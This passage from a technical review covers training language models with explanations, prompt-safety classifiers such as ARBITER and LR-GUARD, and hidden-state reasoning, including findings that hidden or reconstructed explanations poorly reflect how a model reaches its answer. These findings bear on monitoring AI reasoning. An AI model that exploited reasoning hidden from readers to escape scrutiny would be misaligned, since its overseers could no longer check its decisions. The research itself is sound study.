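$$\text{IG}_i \approx (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{p}\sum_{k=1}^{p}\frac{\partial f\!\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{p}(x - x')\right)}{\partial x_i}$$

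Here $x_i$ is the model's numerical representation of token $i$, and $f$ is its output for the label. The researchers applied this formula to a GPT-2 model that wrote its explanation before the label. They then kept the 15 highest-scoring tokens of each explanation and placed them after the label. For the baseball question, these tokens included "strength", "throw" and "faster".

Students trained on these lists beat students trained on the full explanations in seven of the nine comparisons, by one point on average. Shuffling the lists made little difference.

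Words that people chose were less useful than words chosen by integrated gradients. Crowd workers marked up to 15 words in each of about 2,000 QuaRel explanations. Their lists raised accuracy over the baseline by 8.0 points for GPT-2, 1.6 for Phi-1.5 and 1.4 for Gemma-2B, while the lists from integrated gradients raised it by 12.2, 5.9 and 5.6. The workers picked only 59% of the tokens that the gradient method picked. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that different instructions might have produced different lists.

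They also tried the 15 words closest in meaning to the label according to Word2Vec, an older system that groups words by the contexts they appear in. These words were chosen without regard to the question. Accuracy stayed within 1.4 points of the baseline in every case, so to produce the gain, the words had to connect the label to the question.

A separate test examined the effect of extra computation by training GPT-2 with a fixed number of meaningless tokens before each label. As the number of tokens increased, accuracy rose, levelled off at about 11 tokens and later declined. It never matched the accuracy of the model trained on real explanations. Filler before the label gives the model more passes through its layers before it answers, so this test does not show what filler after the label would do.

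All of this evidence comes from English multiple-choice questions, with one score per condition and no measure of how much repeated runs vary.

### One-sentence reasons and LoRA

Alderete and colleagues repeated their runs many times, which makes their work on prompt safety a firmer test, although of a single task. Most of it concerns LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which adds a small trainable term to a frozen weight matrix $W$:

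$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{r}}\,BA$$

$W$ is a $d \times k$ matrix, $B$ is $d \times r$, and $A$ is $r \times k$. The rank $r$ is small, so $B$ and $A$ together contain far fewer numbers than $W$. With the rank of 16 used here, a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix has 1,048,576 weights, and its LoRA addition has 32,768. The factor $\alpha/\sqrt{r}$ scales the addition (the original LoRA uses $\alpha/r$). $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from the unchanged model.

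The teacher model, Ministral 3 8B, received each of 29,095 prompts with its human label and wrote one sentence describing the request and why it justified the label. Training on these sentences raised balanced accuracy by 4.0 points with LoRA (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 5.4) and by 1.3 points with full fine-tuning (just below zero to 2.5), so only the LoRA gain is statistically significant. The researchers had expected the sentences to be harder for LoRA to learn than for full fine-tuning.

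The size of the gain is less certain, because it shrinks to 2.3 points (90% interval 1.2 to 3.5) against the stronger verdict-only model trained at half the learning rate. Including the reason still helps, but perhaps only about half as much as the main result suggests.

### Reasons borrowed from other prompts

Alderete and colleagues then retrained the LoRA model with three substitutes for the reason. One was a fixed sentence stating that the text above had been read in full and that the same sentence followed every verdict. The other two were reasons the teacher had written for different prompts. For example, a reason describing a neutral request for travel information, written for a prompt about local traffic congestion, might now follow a harmless question about cooking.

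| Text after the verdict | Balanced accuracy | Share of the gain kept | Harmless prompts flagged as unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7 | – | 66.0 |
| Fixed sentence | 78.2 | None | 58.1 |
| Reason for another prompt, any label | 80.3 | 42% | 44.3 |
| Reason for another prompt, same label | 81.1 | 60% | 40.7 |
| The prompt's own reason | 82.7 | 100% | 29.1 |

The prompt's own reason beat both kinds of borrowed reason, so some of the gain depends on content about the particular prompt, and agreement with the label is not enough to produce all of it. The borrowed reasons still kept part of the gain, which suggests that specific content is not the only thing that matters. However, the advantage of any-label reasons over no reason could be as low as 0.16 points, and the researchers warn that a change of software between the two sets of runs could have shifted the scores by that much. The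 difference between the two borrowed conditions, 0.8 points, is too small to count as evidence that agreement matters.

It is surprising that borrowed reasons helped at all. The student reads the prompt $x$ and the label $y$ before it predicts the reason $r$. When the reason comes from a random prompt with the same label,

$$p(r \mid x, y) = p(r \mid y)$$

and the best prediction ignores the prompt. Such a reason cannot teach the student anything about the prompt it follows. It can at most teach how people talk about safe and unsafe requests, or alter the course of training in some other way.

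One such alteration could be a smaller effective learning rate. The researchers used AdamW, an optimiser that divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient. Suppose the label's gradient has a typical size $s$ and a borrowed reason adds an unrelated gradient of size $n$. The label's part of the step then shrinks from about $\eta$ to

$$\eta\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2+n^2}}$$

If $n$ is 1.7 times $s$, the model in effect trains on the label at half the learning rate. When the researchers halved the verdict-only model's learning rate directly, it reached 80.4%, almost exactly the score with any-label reasons.

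This account would also explain why the fixed sentence failed. The student learned the sentence within a few hundred steps, after which the sentence produced almost no gradient, while the loss on borrowed reasons stayed near 1.55 per token to the end. The researchers did not test this account, but it fits their figures. If it is right, only the prompt's own reason has a clear advantage over a well-tuned baseline.

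### Unfamiliar prompts and false alarms

The reasons made a bigger difference on prompts unlike those in training. WildJailbreak contains synthetic prompts, many of which disguise a harmful request. ToxicChat contains messages from real users, and OR-Bench consists mostly of harmless prompts that look harmful, with a smaller set of harmful ones. The table also includes the teacher's results, which the researchers got by prompting it for a verdict without training it.

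| Test (percent) | LoRA, verdict | LoRA, verdict and reason | Full, verdict | Full, verdict and reason | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak, balanced accuracy | 55.7 | 69.0 | 57.7 | 68.7 | 77.7 |
| ToxicChat, balanced accuracy | 76.8 | 84.5 | 77.8 | 86.3 | 80.2 |
| OR-Bench, harmless prompts flagged | 66.0 | 29.1 | 45.7 | 34.2 | 2.6 |
| OR-Bench, harmful prompts flagged | 81.8 | 88.4 | 73.9 | 93.0 | 94.7 |

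With LoRA, false alarms on harmless prompts fell by 37 points, with a 95% interval from 24 to 50. The model also caught more of the harmful prompts, so it was not simply flagging fewer prompts of every kind. The drop with full fine-tuning is less certain, because the false-alarm rate varied by 13 to 18 points between runs.

Most of the drop in false alarms didn't require a reason about the right prompt. Reasons borrowed from other prompts cut false alarms by 25 points when the two prompts had the same label and by 22 when the labels could differ. A student that learns only the verdict can do well on familiar prompts by reacting to alarming words. A reason for a safe verdict may teach it to look past those words, because the reason describes what the user actually wants. Even the best student flagged more than a quarter of the harmless prompts, about ten times the teacher's rate.

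### Random words that helped

The fixed sentence brought no gain, but Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025) report in *Regularization Through Reasoning* that even explanations made of random words improved a classifier. They attribute this to regularisation, meaning anything in training that discourages a model from memorising its examples. *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2022) had already raised the possibility that training on explanations with little explanatory power reduces overfitting.

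Shah and colleagues trained Mistral-7B to rate conversations for naturalness, comprehensiveness and relevance to the topic. Three language models scored each conversation in response to four prompts and explained their scores. The average of the 12 scores became the label, and one of the three models merged the 12 explanations into one. Training with explanations beat label-only training on all 18 combinations of dataset and rated quality. Explanations of the confidence in the rating worked about as well as explanations of the rating itself, perhaps because the two use much the same words.

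For the test with random words, the researchers mixed conversations from all six datasets and trained on naturalness ratings. The table gives the mean squared error averaged over seven test sets, and lower is better.

| Text added to the rating | Mean squared error | Share of the improvement kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0179 | – |
| Random dictionary words | 0.0168 | 20% |
| Random words from any explanation | 0.0154 | 45% |
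| Random words from explanations with the same rating | 0.0150 | 53% |
| The conversation's own explanation | 0.0124 | 100% |

The two studies' results agree closely where their tests were similar. Text from other items kept 42% of the gain in the safety study and 45% here, while text from other items with the same label kept 60% and 53%. The tasks and measures differed, so the closeness is partly luck, but the conditions rank in the same order in both studies. In both, a large part of the gain required an item's own explanation.

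The results appear to conflict because the two studies used different kinds of meaningless text. Alderete and colleagues used the same sentence every time, whereas Shah and colleagues drew new dictionary words for each conversation. Shah and colleagues' student could never learn to predict these words, so they kept affecting its weights throughout training. Even this effect was weak, since the dictionary words kept only a fifth of the improvement and did no better than labels alone on several test sets.

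Other differences between the studies are less likely to matter. Shah and colleagues do not state whether the rating came before or after the explanation. They measured test loss on ratings alone and suggest that explanations may help even when the deployed model doesn't need them, which points to the rating coming first. The results also point to this order, because otherwise the model would have had to generate the random words before its answer, and Wadhwa and colleagues' student models failed badly when they had to write jumbled text first.

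The explanations also differed in length: the safety classifier's reasons averaged 34 tokens, while those in the mixed dataset's conversations ran to more than 150 words. But when Shah and colleagues cut the explanations short, 25 to 50 words were enough for most of the benefit. If length alone produced the gain, the gain should have kept growing as the explanations got longer.

Model size is harder to rule out, because the safety classifier had 400 million parameters and Mistral-7B has about 17 times as many. But both studies used LoRA with a rank of 16, and borrowed text helped by a similar proportion at both sizes, so size isn't needed to explain the results.

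Some of the evidence for regularisation comes from longer training. Models trained on labels alone often began to overfit after one pass through the data, and their test loss rose, while models trained with explanations stayed stable. A lower learning rate might have had a similar effect. The researchers used one rate for all conditions, so random words may have compensated for a rate that was too high for labels alone.

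Studies of the models' internal layers have not settled which part of an explanation produces the gain. Wadhwa and colleagues tracked GPT-2's answer from layer to layer, using questions that all their versions of the model got right. The label-first model usually gave the right label a probability above 0.6 by layer 32, compared with layer 44 for the label-only model. Training on explanations therefore seemed to make the model reach its answer in an earlier layer. Shah and colleagues found that training on explanations made Mistral's later layers more uncertain but, in most cases, its last layer more confident, which they interpret as deliberation. Their measure covers every possible next token, not just the right label, so the two findings may be compatible. Neither study shows that the change inside the model caused the gain in accuracy.

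### When the text comes before the answer

In explanation-first training, the student must also be able to write the explanation. Coherent text can meet this condition even when it is about the wrong problem, but shuffled text can't. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) reports an experiment in which models learned to find paths through mazes. The training target was a record of a search through the maze, followed by the correct path. In one version, the researchers gave each maze the search record of an unrelated maze. On one test set, the model trained on these swapped records wrote no valid search records but solved 95.4% of the mazes, compared with 62.1% for the model trained on matching records.

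A search record has a strict format, so a model can learn to write one fluently even if the record is unrelated to the maze. The model then seems to find the path by other means. The stated steps do not help it compute, though the extra tokens may.

Matching explanations to their questions mattered more in a medical setting. Alderete and colleagues report that Martinelli, Papa and Pereira (2026), in *Audit Before You Distill*, used LoRA to train a compact medical model to write explanations before its answers. Explanations that belonged to their questions improved the model more than explanations shuffled between questions. The experiment did not control whether the shuffled explanations supported the same answers as the originals, so they may have done worse because they were irrelevant, because they argued for the wrong option, or both.

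A student model can benefit from training on explanations that end in the wrong answer. *Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that training on model-written reasoning with wrong final answers could improve a student more than training on correct solutions written by people. The paper's explanation is that the model-written text is closer to what the student would write itself, and many of its steps may be right. Having a model rephrase the human solutions also helped. Bhambri and colleagues also found that wrong steps need not reduce accuracy, although in one of their comparisons correct steps led to better answers.

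None of these findings carries over directly to label-first training. A familiar style helps a student that has to write its reasoning at test time, which a student that stops at the label doesn't do.

### A test that could decide between the explanations

A decisive experiment would train the same model on the same items several times, changing only the text after the label. The conditions would be no text, a fixed sentence, new random words for each item, an explanation from another item with the same label, an explanation from an item with a different label, the item's own explanation shuffled, and that explanation intact. All texts would be the same length, and the label would have a fixed share of the loss. A second set of runs would put the text before the label.

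The researchers would have to choose the learning rate separately for each condition, using data kept apart from the test set. Without this, a substitute can look helpful merely because it slows down training on the label. They would also need enough repeated runs. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $\delta$ points between two conditions, when repeated runs have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the number of runs per condition is about

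$$n = 2\left(\frac{2.8\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

Detecting a difference of one point takes 63 runs when $\sigma$ is 2, as it was for the verdict-only LoRA model. Better tuning might reduce that number considerably. When Alderete and colleagues tuned the learning rate of a related model, its standard deviation fell to 0.65, which would require only 7 runs. Their whole study took 109 hours of computing on rented graphics cards and cost $88.60, so even 63 runs are affordable for a model of this size.

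None of these studies included a neutral summary of the item that gives no reason for the label. The safety reasons had to describe what each prompt asked for as well as justify the verdict, and the description alone may have produced the gain. If tuning on random words worked as well as tuning on the real explanation, regularisation would account for the gain. If the shuffled explanation worked as well and random words did not, the relevant words would be enough without the reasoning. If a neutral summary worked as well, the student would have gained from learning to describe what it reads, without needing an explanation.

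## What written reasoning costs at test time and how the cost can be cut

A student that reasons first has to write an explanation for every question, and language models write much more slowly than they read.

A model processes all its input tokens in parallel, in a phase called prefill. It then generates its output one token at a time, in a phase called decoding.

Reading a token takes about as much arithmetic as writing one. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with $P$ parameters that reads $n_{\text{in}}$ tokens and writes $n_{\text{out}}$ needs about

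$$\text{compute} \approx 2P\,(n_{\text{in}} + n_{\text{out}})$$

operations. This leaves out the cost of comparing each token with all the earlier ones, which matters mainly for very long texts. Latency, the time until the answer is complete, depends much more on the output:

$$\text{latency} \approx t_{\text{prefill}} + n_{\text{out}}\,t_{\text{token}}$$

Decoding is slow because the hardware must fetch all the model's weights from memory for every token the model generates. At two bytes per weight, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes, so a graphics card that reads 2 terabytes a second needs 8 milliseconds per token just to fetch the weights. During prefill, when the model processes the input, one fetch serves all the input tokens.

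In this hypothetical example, an 8-billion-parameter model reads a 500-token question. Prefill takes 50 milliseconds, and each generated token takes 10 milliseconds. The last column shows a larger model that answers directly, assuming that its times grow in proportion to its size.

| | 8 billion, direct | 8 billion, reasoning first | 12.8 billion, direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens written | 1 | 300 | 1 |
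| Operations (trillions) | 8.0 | 12.8 | 12.8 |
| Latency (milliseconds) | 60 | 3,050 | 96 |

Reasoning before answering raises the 8-billion-parameter model's compute by a factor of 1.6 and its latency by a factor of 51. The same compute could run a direct-answering model of about 12.8 billion parameters, which would need more memory but reply in a tenth of a second. In Boizard and colleagues' results, the larger direct-answering model is usually the better choice on tasks with fixed labels. With 10,000 tokens of reasoning, the 8-billion-parameter model would need 21 times the compute of a direct answer and take 100 seconds.

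Measurements fit the latency formula well. In *CODI*, Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025) timed a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on GSM8K problems. It took 0.16 seconds to answer directly, 0.73 seconds with an average of 25.4 reasoning tokens and 1.62 seconds with 68.8. The reasoning therefore added about 22 and 21 milliseconds per token, respectively.

### Batching and training costs

A server can use less processor time per answer by processing many questions in a batch, because one fetch of the weights then produces the next token for every question. But batching does not shorten the wait for any one answer. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) reports timings for ARBITER, a model that reasons before it judges whether a chatbot prompt is safe. ARBITER took 9.8 seconds for a single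 prompt and 0.66 seconds per prompt in batches of 50, which works out to about 33 seconds for a whole batch.

As batches grow, the bottleneck shifts from fetching weights to arithmetic. In the invented example, the cost of reasoning first would fall from about 51 times that of a direct answer towards 1.6 times. A company that processes a million documents overnight therefore pays a much smaller premium for reasoning than one that answers each customer immediately.

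Explanations also require a one-off use of compute, because a teacher has to write them and the student has to train on them. Training takes about three times as much compute per token as running the model. Suppose a teacher with 70 billion parameters reads 10,000 questions of 500 tokens and writes 300 tokens about each. This takes about $1.1 \times 10^{18}$ operations, and training an 8-billion-parameter student on the explanations for one pass adds about $0.14 \times 10^{18}$. If the student reasons first, each answer takes $4.8 \times 10^{12}$ more operations than a direct one, so the extra compute at test time exceeds the one-off compute after about 260,000 questions.

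Chain-of-thought augmentation has the same one-off cost but no extra cost per question at test time. The teacher's share of the one-off cost can be much larger if it writes many explanations for each training question, as Ho and colleagues' teacher did, or if the researchers discard many of them.

### Training a model to manage with less reasoning

A reasoning model often continues to write after it has enough to answer. Silvestri and Cetin (2026), in *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation*, trained models to answer well from incomplete reasoning. The teacher is a frozen copy of the student, so the method needs no larger model. The teacher writes its full reasoning $r$ and an answer $y$. The student then sees only an opening part of that reasoning, $\bar r$, whose length is a random share of the whole. It learns to match the probabilities that the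 teacher gave to the answer tokens after the full reasoning:

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{KL}\big(p_{\text{teacher}}(y \mid x, r)\,\|\,p_{\text{student}}(y \mid x, \bar r)\big)$$

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they match. When $\bar r$ is nearly empty, the student in effect learns from a teacher that has reasoned how to answer directly.

The table gives the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model before and after this training. The researchers stopped the reasoning at each limit and made the model answer.

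| Limit on reasoning tokens | GSM8K, before | GSM8K, after | MATH-500, before | MATH-500, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 26.3 | 63.5 | 21.2 | 25.8 |
| 256 | 54.7 | 86.3 | 26.0 | 35.2 |
| 512 | 83.2 | 92.1 | 45.4 | 58.0 |
| 1,024 | 91.6 | 93.0 | 67.0 | 76.0 |
| 8,192 | 94.5 | 93.6 | 91.4 | 91.2 |

After training, the model also wrote less when it had room to continue, although the loss did not reward brevity. At the highest limit, its correct answers used an average of 247 reasoning tokens on GSM8K, down from 783, and 1,570 on MATH-500, down from 2,810. Silvestri and Cetin chose the best of four saved versions by its score on the evaluation questions, so the accuracy figures after training may be slightly too high.

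For the GSM8K version, the teacher wrote about 7 million tokens for 8,000 training prompts. The student saves roughly 600 tokens per question, so after about 12,000 questions it has saved as many tokens as the teacher wrote. This comparison leaves out the compute used to update the student's weights.

But on Dolci, a harder set of mathematics problems, the method lowered accuracy at the highest limit from 34.2% to 24.2%. The teacher's reasoning on these problems was often close to the 8,192-token limit, so the student probably learned from many answers the teacher had guessed when it ran out of tokens. Training on GSM8K prompts instead raised the Dolci score to 39.3% but lowered the MATH-500 score to 86.2%.

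### Skipping the parts that the answer does not need

A model can also learn to leave out whole passages. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (*Skip-Thinking*, 2025) divided each explanation into two or four chunks, depending on the task, and trained a small student on one chunk at a time. They then removed each chunk in turn and had the student continue without it. If the student still reached the right answer, they treated the chunk as unnecessary. They then trained a new student, starting from the original pretrained weights, on both the full and shortened explanations.

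The table gives percentage accuracy for a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters. The last column compares the speed of a student that skips unneeded chunks with the speed of one that writes every chunk.

| Task | Ordinary explanation-first | All chunks written | Unneeded chunks skipped | All chunks skipped | Speed-up from skipping unneeded chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 14.44 | 17.77 | 22.77 | 17.22 | 1.33 |
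| SVAMP | 10.66 | 11.33 | 12.33 | 11.00 | 1.38 |
| Tracking Shuffled Objects | 56.88 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 1.89 |
| Last Letter Concatenation | 21.33 | 25.33 | 28.00 | 11.33 | 1.08 |
| StrategyQA | 58.22 | 59.38 | 60.55 | 59.97 | 1.57 |

Skipping chunks did not reduce accuracy on any of these tasks, but the savings were modest. They were smallest on Last Letter Concatenation, in which the model joins the last letters of several words. Each word needs its own step, so the student could skip very little, and its accuracy fell by more than half when it skipped every chunk.

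On Tracking Shuffled Objects, the student scored 100% without writing any reasoning, so the explanations were useful only in training. The arithmetic scores are too low to show much about more capable models. On every task, the paper reports the same figures for label-only training as for ordinary explanation-first training. This looks like a copying error, so we can't tell from these figures whether the explanations helped at all.

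### Reasoning in hidden states

A model can carry out a calculation in its hidden states, the lists of numbers that its layers pass to one another, without putting the steps into words. Deng, Prasad and colleagues (2023) presented the first version of this idea in *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*. They trained a student model to answer using a teacher model's hidden states, then trained another network to predict those states from the question so that the system could run without the teacher. This raised the accuracy of a medium-sized GPT-2 model on five-digit multiplication from 2% to 96%, but the method reached only 22% on GSM8K.

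Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) soon replaced it with a simpler method in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*. They started with a model that wrote out its steps and gradually removed tokens from the beginning of the reasoning during training, until the model answered with no written steps. A small GPT-2 model trained this way solved 99% of nine-digit multiplications, compared with none after label-only training, and was 11 times faster than a model that wrote the steps.

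This result can be reconciled with the argument that a fixed number of layers can't carry out a long calculation, because the model wrote the product from its lowest digit upwards and each digit gave it another pass through its layers. The method did less well on GSM8K, where answers are short. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model scored 51% with the method, compared with 38% after label-only training and 68% with written reasoning.

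Shen and colleagues' method, CODI, gives the model extra passes without extra words. After reading the question, the model takes its last hidden state, passes it through a small network and uses the result as its next input. It does this six times before it answers. The same model also learns to write ordinary reasoning, and training pulls the two modes together at the token just before the answer:

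$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{match}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{l=1}^{M}\big|h^{l}_{\text{written}} - h^{l}_{\text{hidden}}\big|$$

Here $M$ is the number of layers, and $h^l$ is the hidden state at layer $l$ after written or hidden reasoning. Without this term, a GPT-2 model's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 43.7% to 24.5%. Training the 1-billion-parameter Llama model took about 48 hours on one graphics card. It then answered in 0.27 seconds, compared with 0.73 seconds for short written reasoning and 1.62 seconds for reasoning in full sentences.

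CODI almost matched written reasoning in GPT-2 but fell behind in larger models. Fan, Svete and Lee (2026), in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*, compared it with LOTUS, their own method, on GSM8K:

| Model | Label-only | CODI | LOTUS | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million | 19.1 | 42.0 | 44.1 | 42.7 |
| Llama, 1 billion | 28.8 | 52.7 | 57.3 | 58.4 |
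| Llama, 3 billion | 38.3 | 60.8 | 70.0 | 71.5 |

LOTUS places 150 extra positions after the question and runs them all through the whole model together, six times. During training, each position has to predict a particular token of the written reasoning. In a model with 3 billion parameters, this hidden reasoning took 133 milliseconds, compared with 339 for short written reasoning. When the written reasoning was in full sentences, the hidden reasoning took 141 milliseconds and the written reasoning took 964, with almost equal accuracy (68.1% and 68.4%).

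LOTUS saves time but uses more compute than written reasoning. Its six passes over 150 positions are about 900 token computations, whereas the short written reasoning for these problems has about 25 tokens. LOTUS is faster because it makes only six passes in sequence, and each pass uses hardware that would otherwise be largely idle. Fan and colleagues measured one question at a time. In a large batch, where the hardware is already busy, LOTUS could be slower than written reasoning.

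Similar methods give comparable savings. *LoRi* (2026) reports that reasoning in five hidden steps was 5.1 times faster than written reasoning in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos, 2026) presents FLaRe, which kept 97% of the accuracy of written reasoning at 3.9 times the speed. But most of these tests use grade-school arithmetic, so they provide little evidence about classification.

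### LR-GUARD

Islam and colleagues applied hidden reasoning to classification with LR-GUARD, a model that learns from ARBITER to judge whether prompts are safe. ARBITER writes the best case that a prompt is safe, the best case that it is unsafe, and a comparison of the two. It then writes a short record with the label and the phrases that make the prompt unsafe.

LR-GUARD replaces the three written parts with 32 learned tokens: 8 for the safe case, 8 for the unsafe case and 16 for the comparison. The software adds them to the end of every prompt, so the model processes them in the same prefill pass as the prompt. They therefore give the model more room to work in parallel but, unlike CODI's hidden steps, no additional sequential steps.

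The model is an 8-billion-parameter Llama whose original weights stay frozen. One set of LoRA weights produces the verdict and another writes explanations on request. Training combines three goals:

- The hidden states at each group of learned tokens should resemble ARBITER's hidden states for the matching written part, and the label probabilities should resemble ARBITER's.
- The verdict and the record should match the correct label. The loss averages the label tokens separately, so the rest of the record can't crowd them out.
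- The second set of LoRA weights should be able to write ARBITER's three parts from the stored results of prefill. This goal also shapes the learned tokens.

When ARBITER's label was wrong, the researchers dropped its label and comparison as targets and gave less weight to its two cases. The table gives the time per prompt in milliseconds on one graphics card.

| Output | ARBITER, one at a time | LR-GUARD, one at a time | ARBITER, batches of 50 | LR-GUARD, batches of 50 |
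|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 9,360 | 70 | 558 | 25 |
| Verdict and record | 9,821 | 505 | 664 | 61 |
| Verdict, record and reconstructed explanation | – | 2,800 | – | 145 |

With the full record, LR-GUARD was 19.4 times faster for single prompts and 10.9 times faster in batches of 50. It spent most of the remaining time writing the record. Without the record, it was 133 times faster for single prompts. Reconstructing an explanation adds 2.3 seconds, but if users request an explanation in 1% of cases, the average time rises only from 505 to 528 milliseconds.

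Accuracy stayed about the same. The table gives the F1 score for unsafe prompts, with ARBITER's score before LR-GUARD's in each pair.

| Training set | Tested on AEGIS2.0 | Tested on WildGuardMix | Tested on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | 87.23 / 88.00 | 84.23 / 82.91 | 71.81 / 70.38 |
| WildGuardMix | 81.85 / 82.28 | 89.10 / 88.87 | 67.98 / 69.25 |
| ToxicChat | 78.86 / 79.36 | 73.39 / 73.80 | 82.30 / 83.69 |

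LR-GUARD scored higher in six of the nine comparisons, but no difference exceeded 1.5 points. On XSTest, a set that includes harmless prompts with alarming words, it flagged fewer harmless prompts than ARBITER (4.0% against 4.8%) but missed more harmful ones (4.5% against 3.0%).

These results show that a model can match ARBITER without writing out the reasoning. It is unclear whether the 32 tokens made this possible, because Islam and colleagues did not train the same Llama model on labels alone. Classifiers that write no reasoning also come close. WildGuard scores 88.9 on WildGuardMix, and a T5 model trained on ToxicChat scores 82.21 on that dataset.

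### What a reconstructed explanation shows

Like a label-first student, LR-GUARD writes its explanation after it has chosen a label, so the explanation can't influence the decision. Islam and colleagues had one annotator compare 100 reconstructed explanations with ARBITER's. In 72 cases, all three parts of the explanation kept their meaning. The conclusion matched LR-GUARD's label in 85 cases, and in the other 15 the explanation did not support the model's decision.

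Even an accurate reconstruction is weak evidence of how the model reached its verdict, because it is generated from stored results that include the prompt as well as the learned tokens. A language model with 8 billion parameters could probably write a plausible case for and against a prompt just by reading it. Reconstructing explanations with the learned tokens removed, or replaced by those from another prompt, would show how much the tokens contribute.

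The researchers tested the learned tokens' effect on the verdict by swapping in hidden states from another prompt. The model's confidence in the right label rose on average when the two prompts had the same label and generally fell when they had opposite labels, so the tokens do affect the decision. But states from an unrelated prompt would hardly help if the tokens encoded a detailed argument about the original prompt, so they may encode little more than a leaning towards safe or unsafe.

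Other studies have found the same gap between what people can read in hidden states and what the model uses. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, looked for the intermediate results of arithmetic problems in the hidden steps of several GPT-2 models. A control model that passed nothing from one step to the next showed more correct intermediate results than CODI, yet solved only 26.4% of the problems, while CODI solved 41.8%. Removing CODI's hidden steps cut its arithmetic score to 25.6% but made no difference on a task that required following links in a graph.

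Ouali and colleagues ran a more direct test. They changed one number in a question, took the model's reasoning for the changed version and inserted it into the original question. The answer followed the inserted reasoning in 97% of cases with written reasoning, 32% with CODI and 37% with the final version of FLaRe. The figure for FLaRe was 76% when the model could solve both versions of the question. Hidden reasoning therefore affected the answer much less than written reasoning did, and a readable version of it is a less reliable guide to why the model gave that answer.

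### When each choice is cheapest

A deadline can rule out written reasoning before any other cost matters. If an answer has to arrive within 100 milliseconds, the model in the invented example has time to write only five tokens. Among the methods that meet the deadline, the cheapest has the lowest value of

$$\text{total cost} = F + N\,(c + e\,k)$$

where $F$ is the one-off cost of explanations and training, $N$ is the number of questions, $c$ is the running cost per question, $e$ is the error rate and $k$ is the cost of an error.

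Label-only training has the lowest $F$, so it is cheapest when there are few questions, when errors cost little or when explanations don't improve accuracy. Chain-of-thought augmentation has the same running cost as label-only training. It suits high volumes and short deadlines, and it pays for itself once the errors it prevents would have cost more than the explanations. If explanations cost $100 more and raise accuracy by one percentage point, augmentation breaks even at a million questions when an error costs one cent, and at 10,000 when an error costs a dollar.

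Written reasoning is worthwhile only if the errors it prevents would cost more than the reasoning itself. On a graphics card that rents for $2 an hour and handles one question at a time, each answer in the invented example costs about 0.17 cents with reasoning and 0.003 cents without. If reasoning improves accuracy by two points, an error must cost more than about 8 cents to justify it. With a gain of 40 points, like the one Zhu and colleagues found in arithmetic, the threshold is about 0.4 cents. Batching lowers both thresholds, so written reasoning is most likely to be worthwhile when the task needs several steps, errors are expensive and the answers can wait. It is not worthwhile at any error cost if it lowers accuracy, as it did in the dementia study.

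Shortened reasoning suits the same tasks at higher volumes, especially when many questions are easy, because the savings across all questions only have to make up for one more round of training. Hidden reasoning is better when a task needs intermediate steps but there is too little time to write them out and nobody has to check them. LOTUS-style reasoning is faster but may use more total compute, so it may be a worse choice when compute is the main constraint rather than waiting time.

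## How the gain depends on starting accuracy, task and model size

Whether explanations are worth their cost depends on how much they raise accuracy, and the gains in published experiments range from well below zero to more than 40 points. Some experiments support the common prediction that explanations help most when baseline accuracy is low, because a model that already answers nearly everything correctly has little left to learn. Other experiments contradict it, and part of the evidence for it comes from how researchers calculate the gain.

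### Points and headroom

Let $b$ be the baseline and $a$ the accuracy of the same model after training with explanations, both in percent. The gain in points $G$ and the gain as a share of headroom $H$ are

$$G = a - b \qquad\qquad H = \frac{a-b}{100-b}$$

$H$ is the gain as a share of the headroom, which is the net share of the baseline model's errors that disappeared. A rise from 40% to 52% is a gain of 12 points, or 20% of the headroom, while a rise from 90% to 94% is only 4 points but 40% of the headroom.

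Percentage points are the right measure for working out costs, because a gain of 4 points avoids 40 errors in every 1,000 questions whatever the baseline. But they can be misleading when comparing how well explanations work for weak and strong models. If explanations removed a fifth of every model's errors, the gain would be 12 points from a baseline of 40% and 2 points from a baseline of 90%, even though the explanations had worked equally well in both cases.

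The share of headroom becomes unstable when baseline accuracy is close to 100%. From a baseline of 98%, a gain of one point is half the headroom, and a few lucky answers can produce it. Wrong labels in the test set also lower the real ceiling. If 3% of the labels are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score about 97%.

Some papers report gains as a percentage of the original model's score, which makes gains from a low start look very large. Shi and colleagues report a 434% improvement for a model that rose from 7.7 to 41.1 on questions about Chinese linguistics. Label-only training raised the same model to 26.9.

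### Tasks missing from the training data

That figure comes from an experiment in which Shi and colleagues trained each model on every kind of task in their Chinese collection except one, then tested it on the one left out. The table compares label-only training with Align, the version of separate-task training that balances the two losses. Each cell gives the baseline score, the Align score, and the gain, both in points and as a share of headroom.

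| Task left out | 0.5 billion | 1.8 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 28.2 → 39.4 (11.2; 16%) | 63.9 → 68.0 (4.1; 11%) | 80.8 → 81.4 (0.6; 3%) |
| Stance detection | 44.5 → 51.0 (6.5; 12%) | 67.8 → 74.3 (6.5; 20%) | 87.0 → 89.4 (2.4; 18%) |
| Chinese linguistics | 26.9 → 41.1 (14.2; 19%) | 43.5 → 47.1 (3.6; 6%) | 52.4 → 53.2 (0.8; 2%) |
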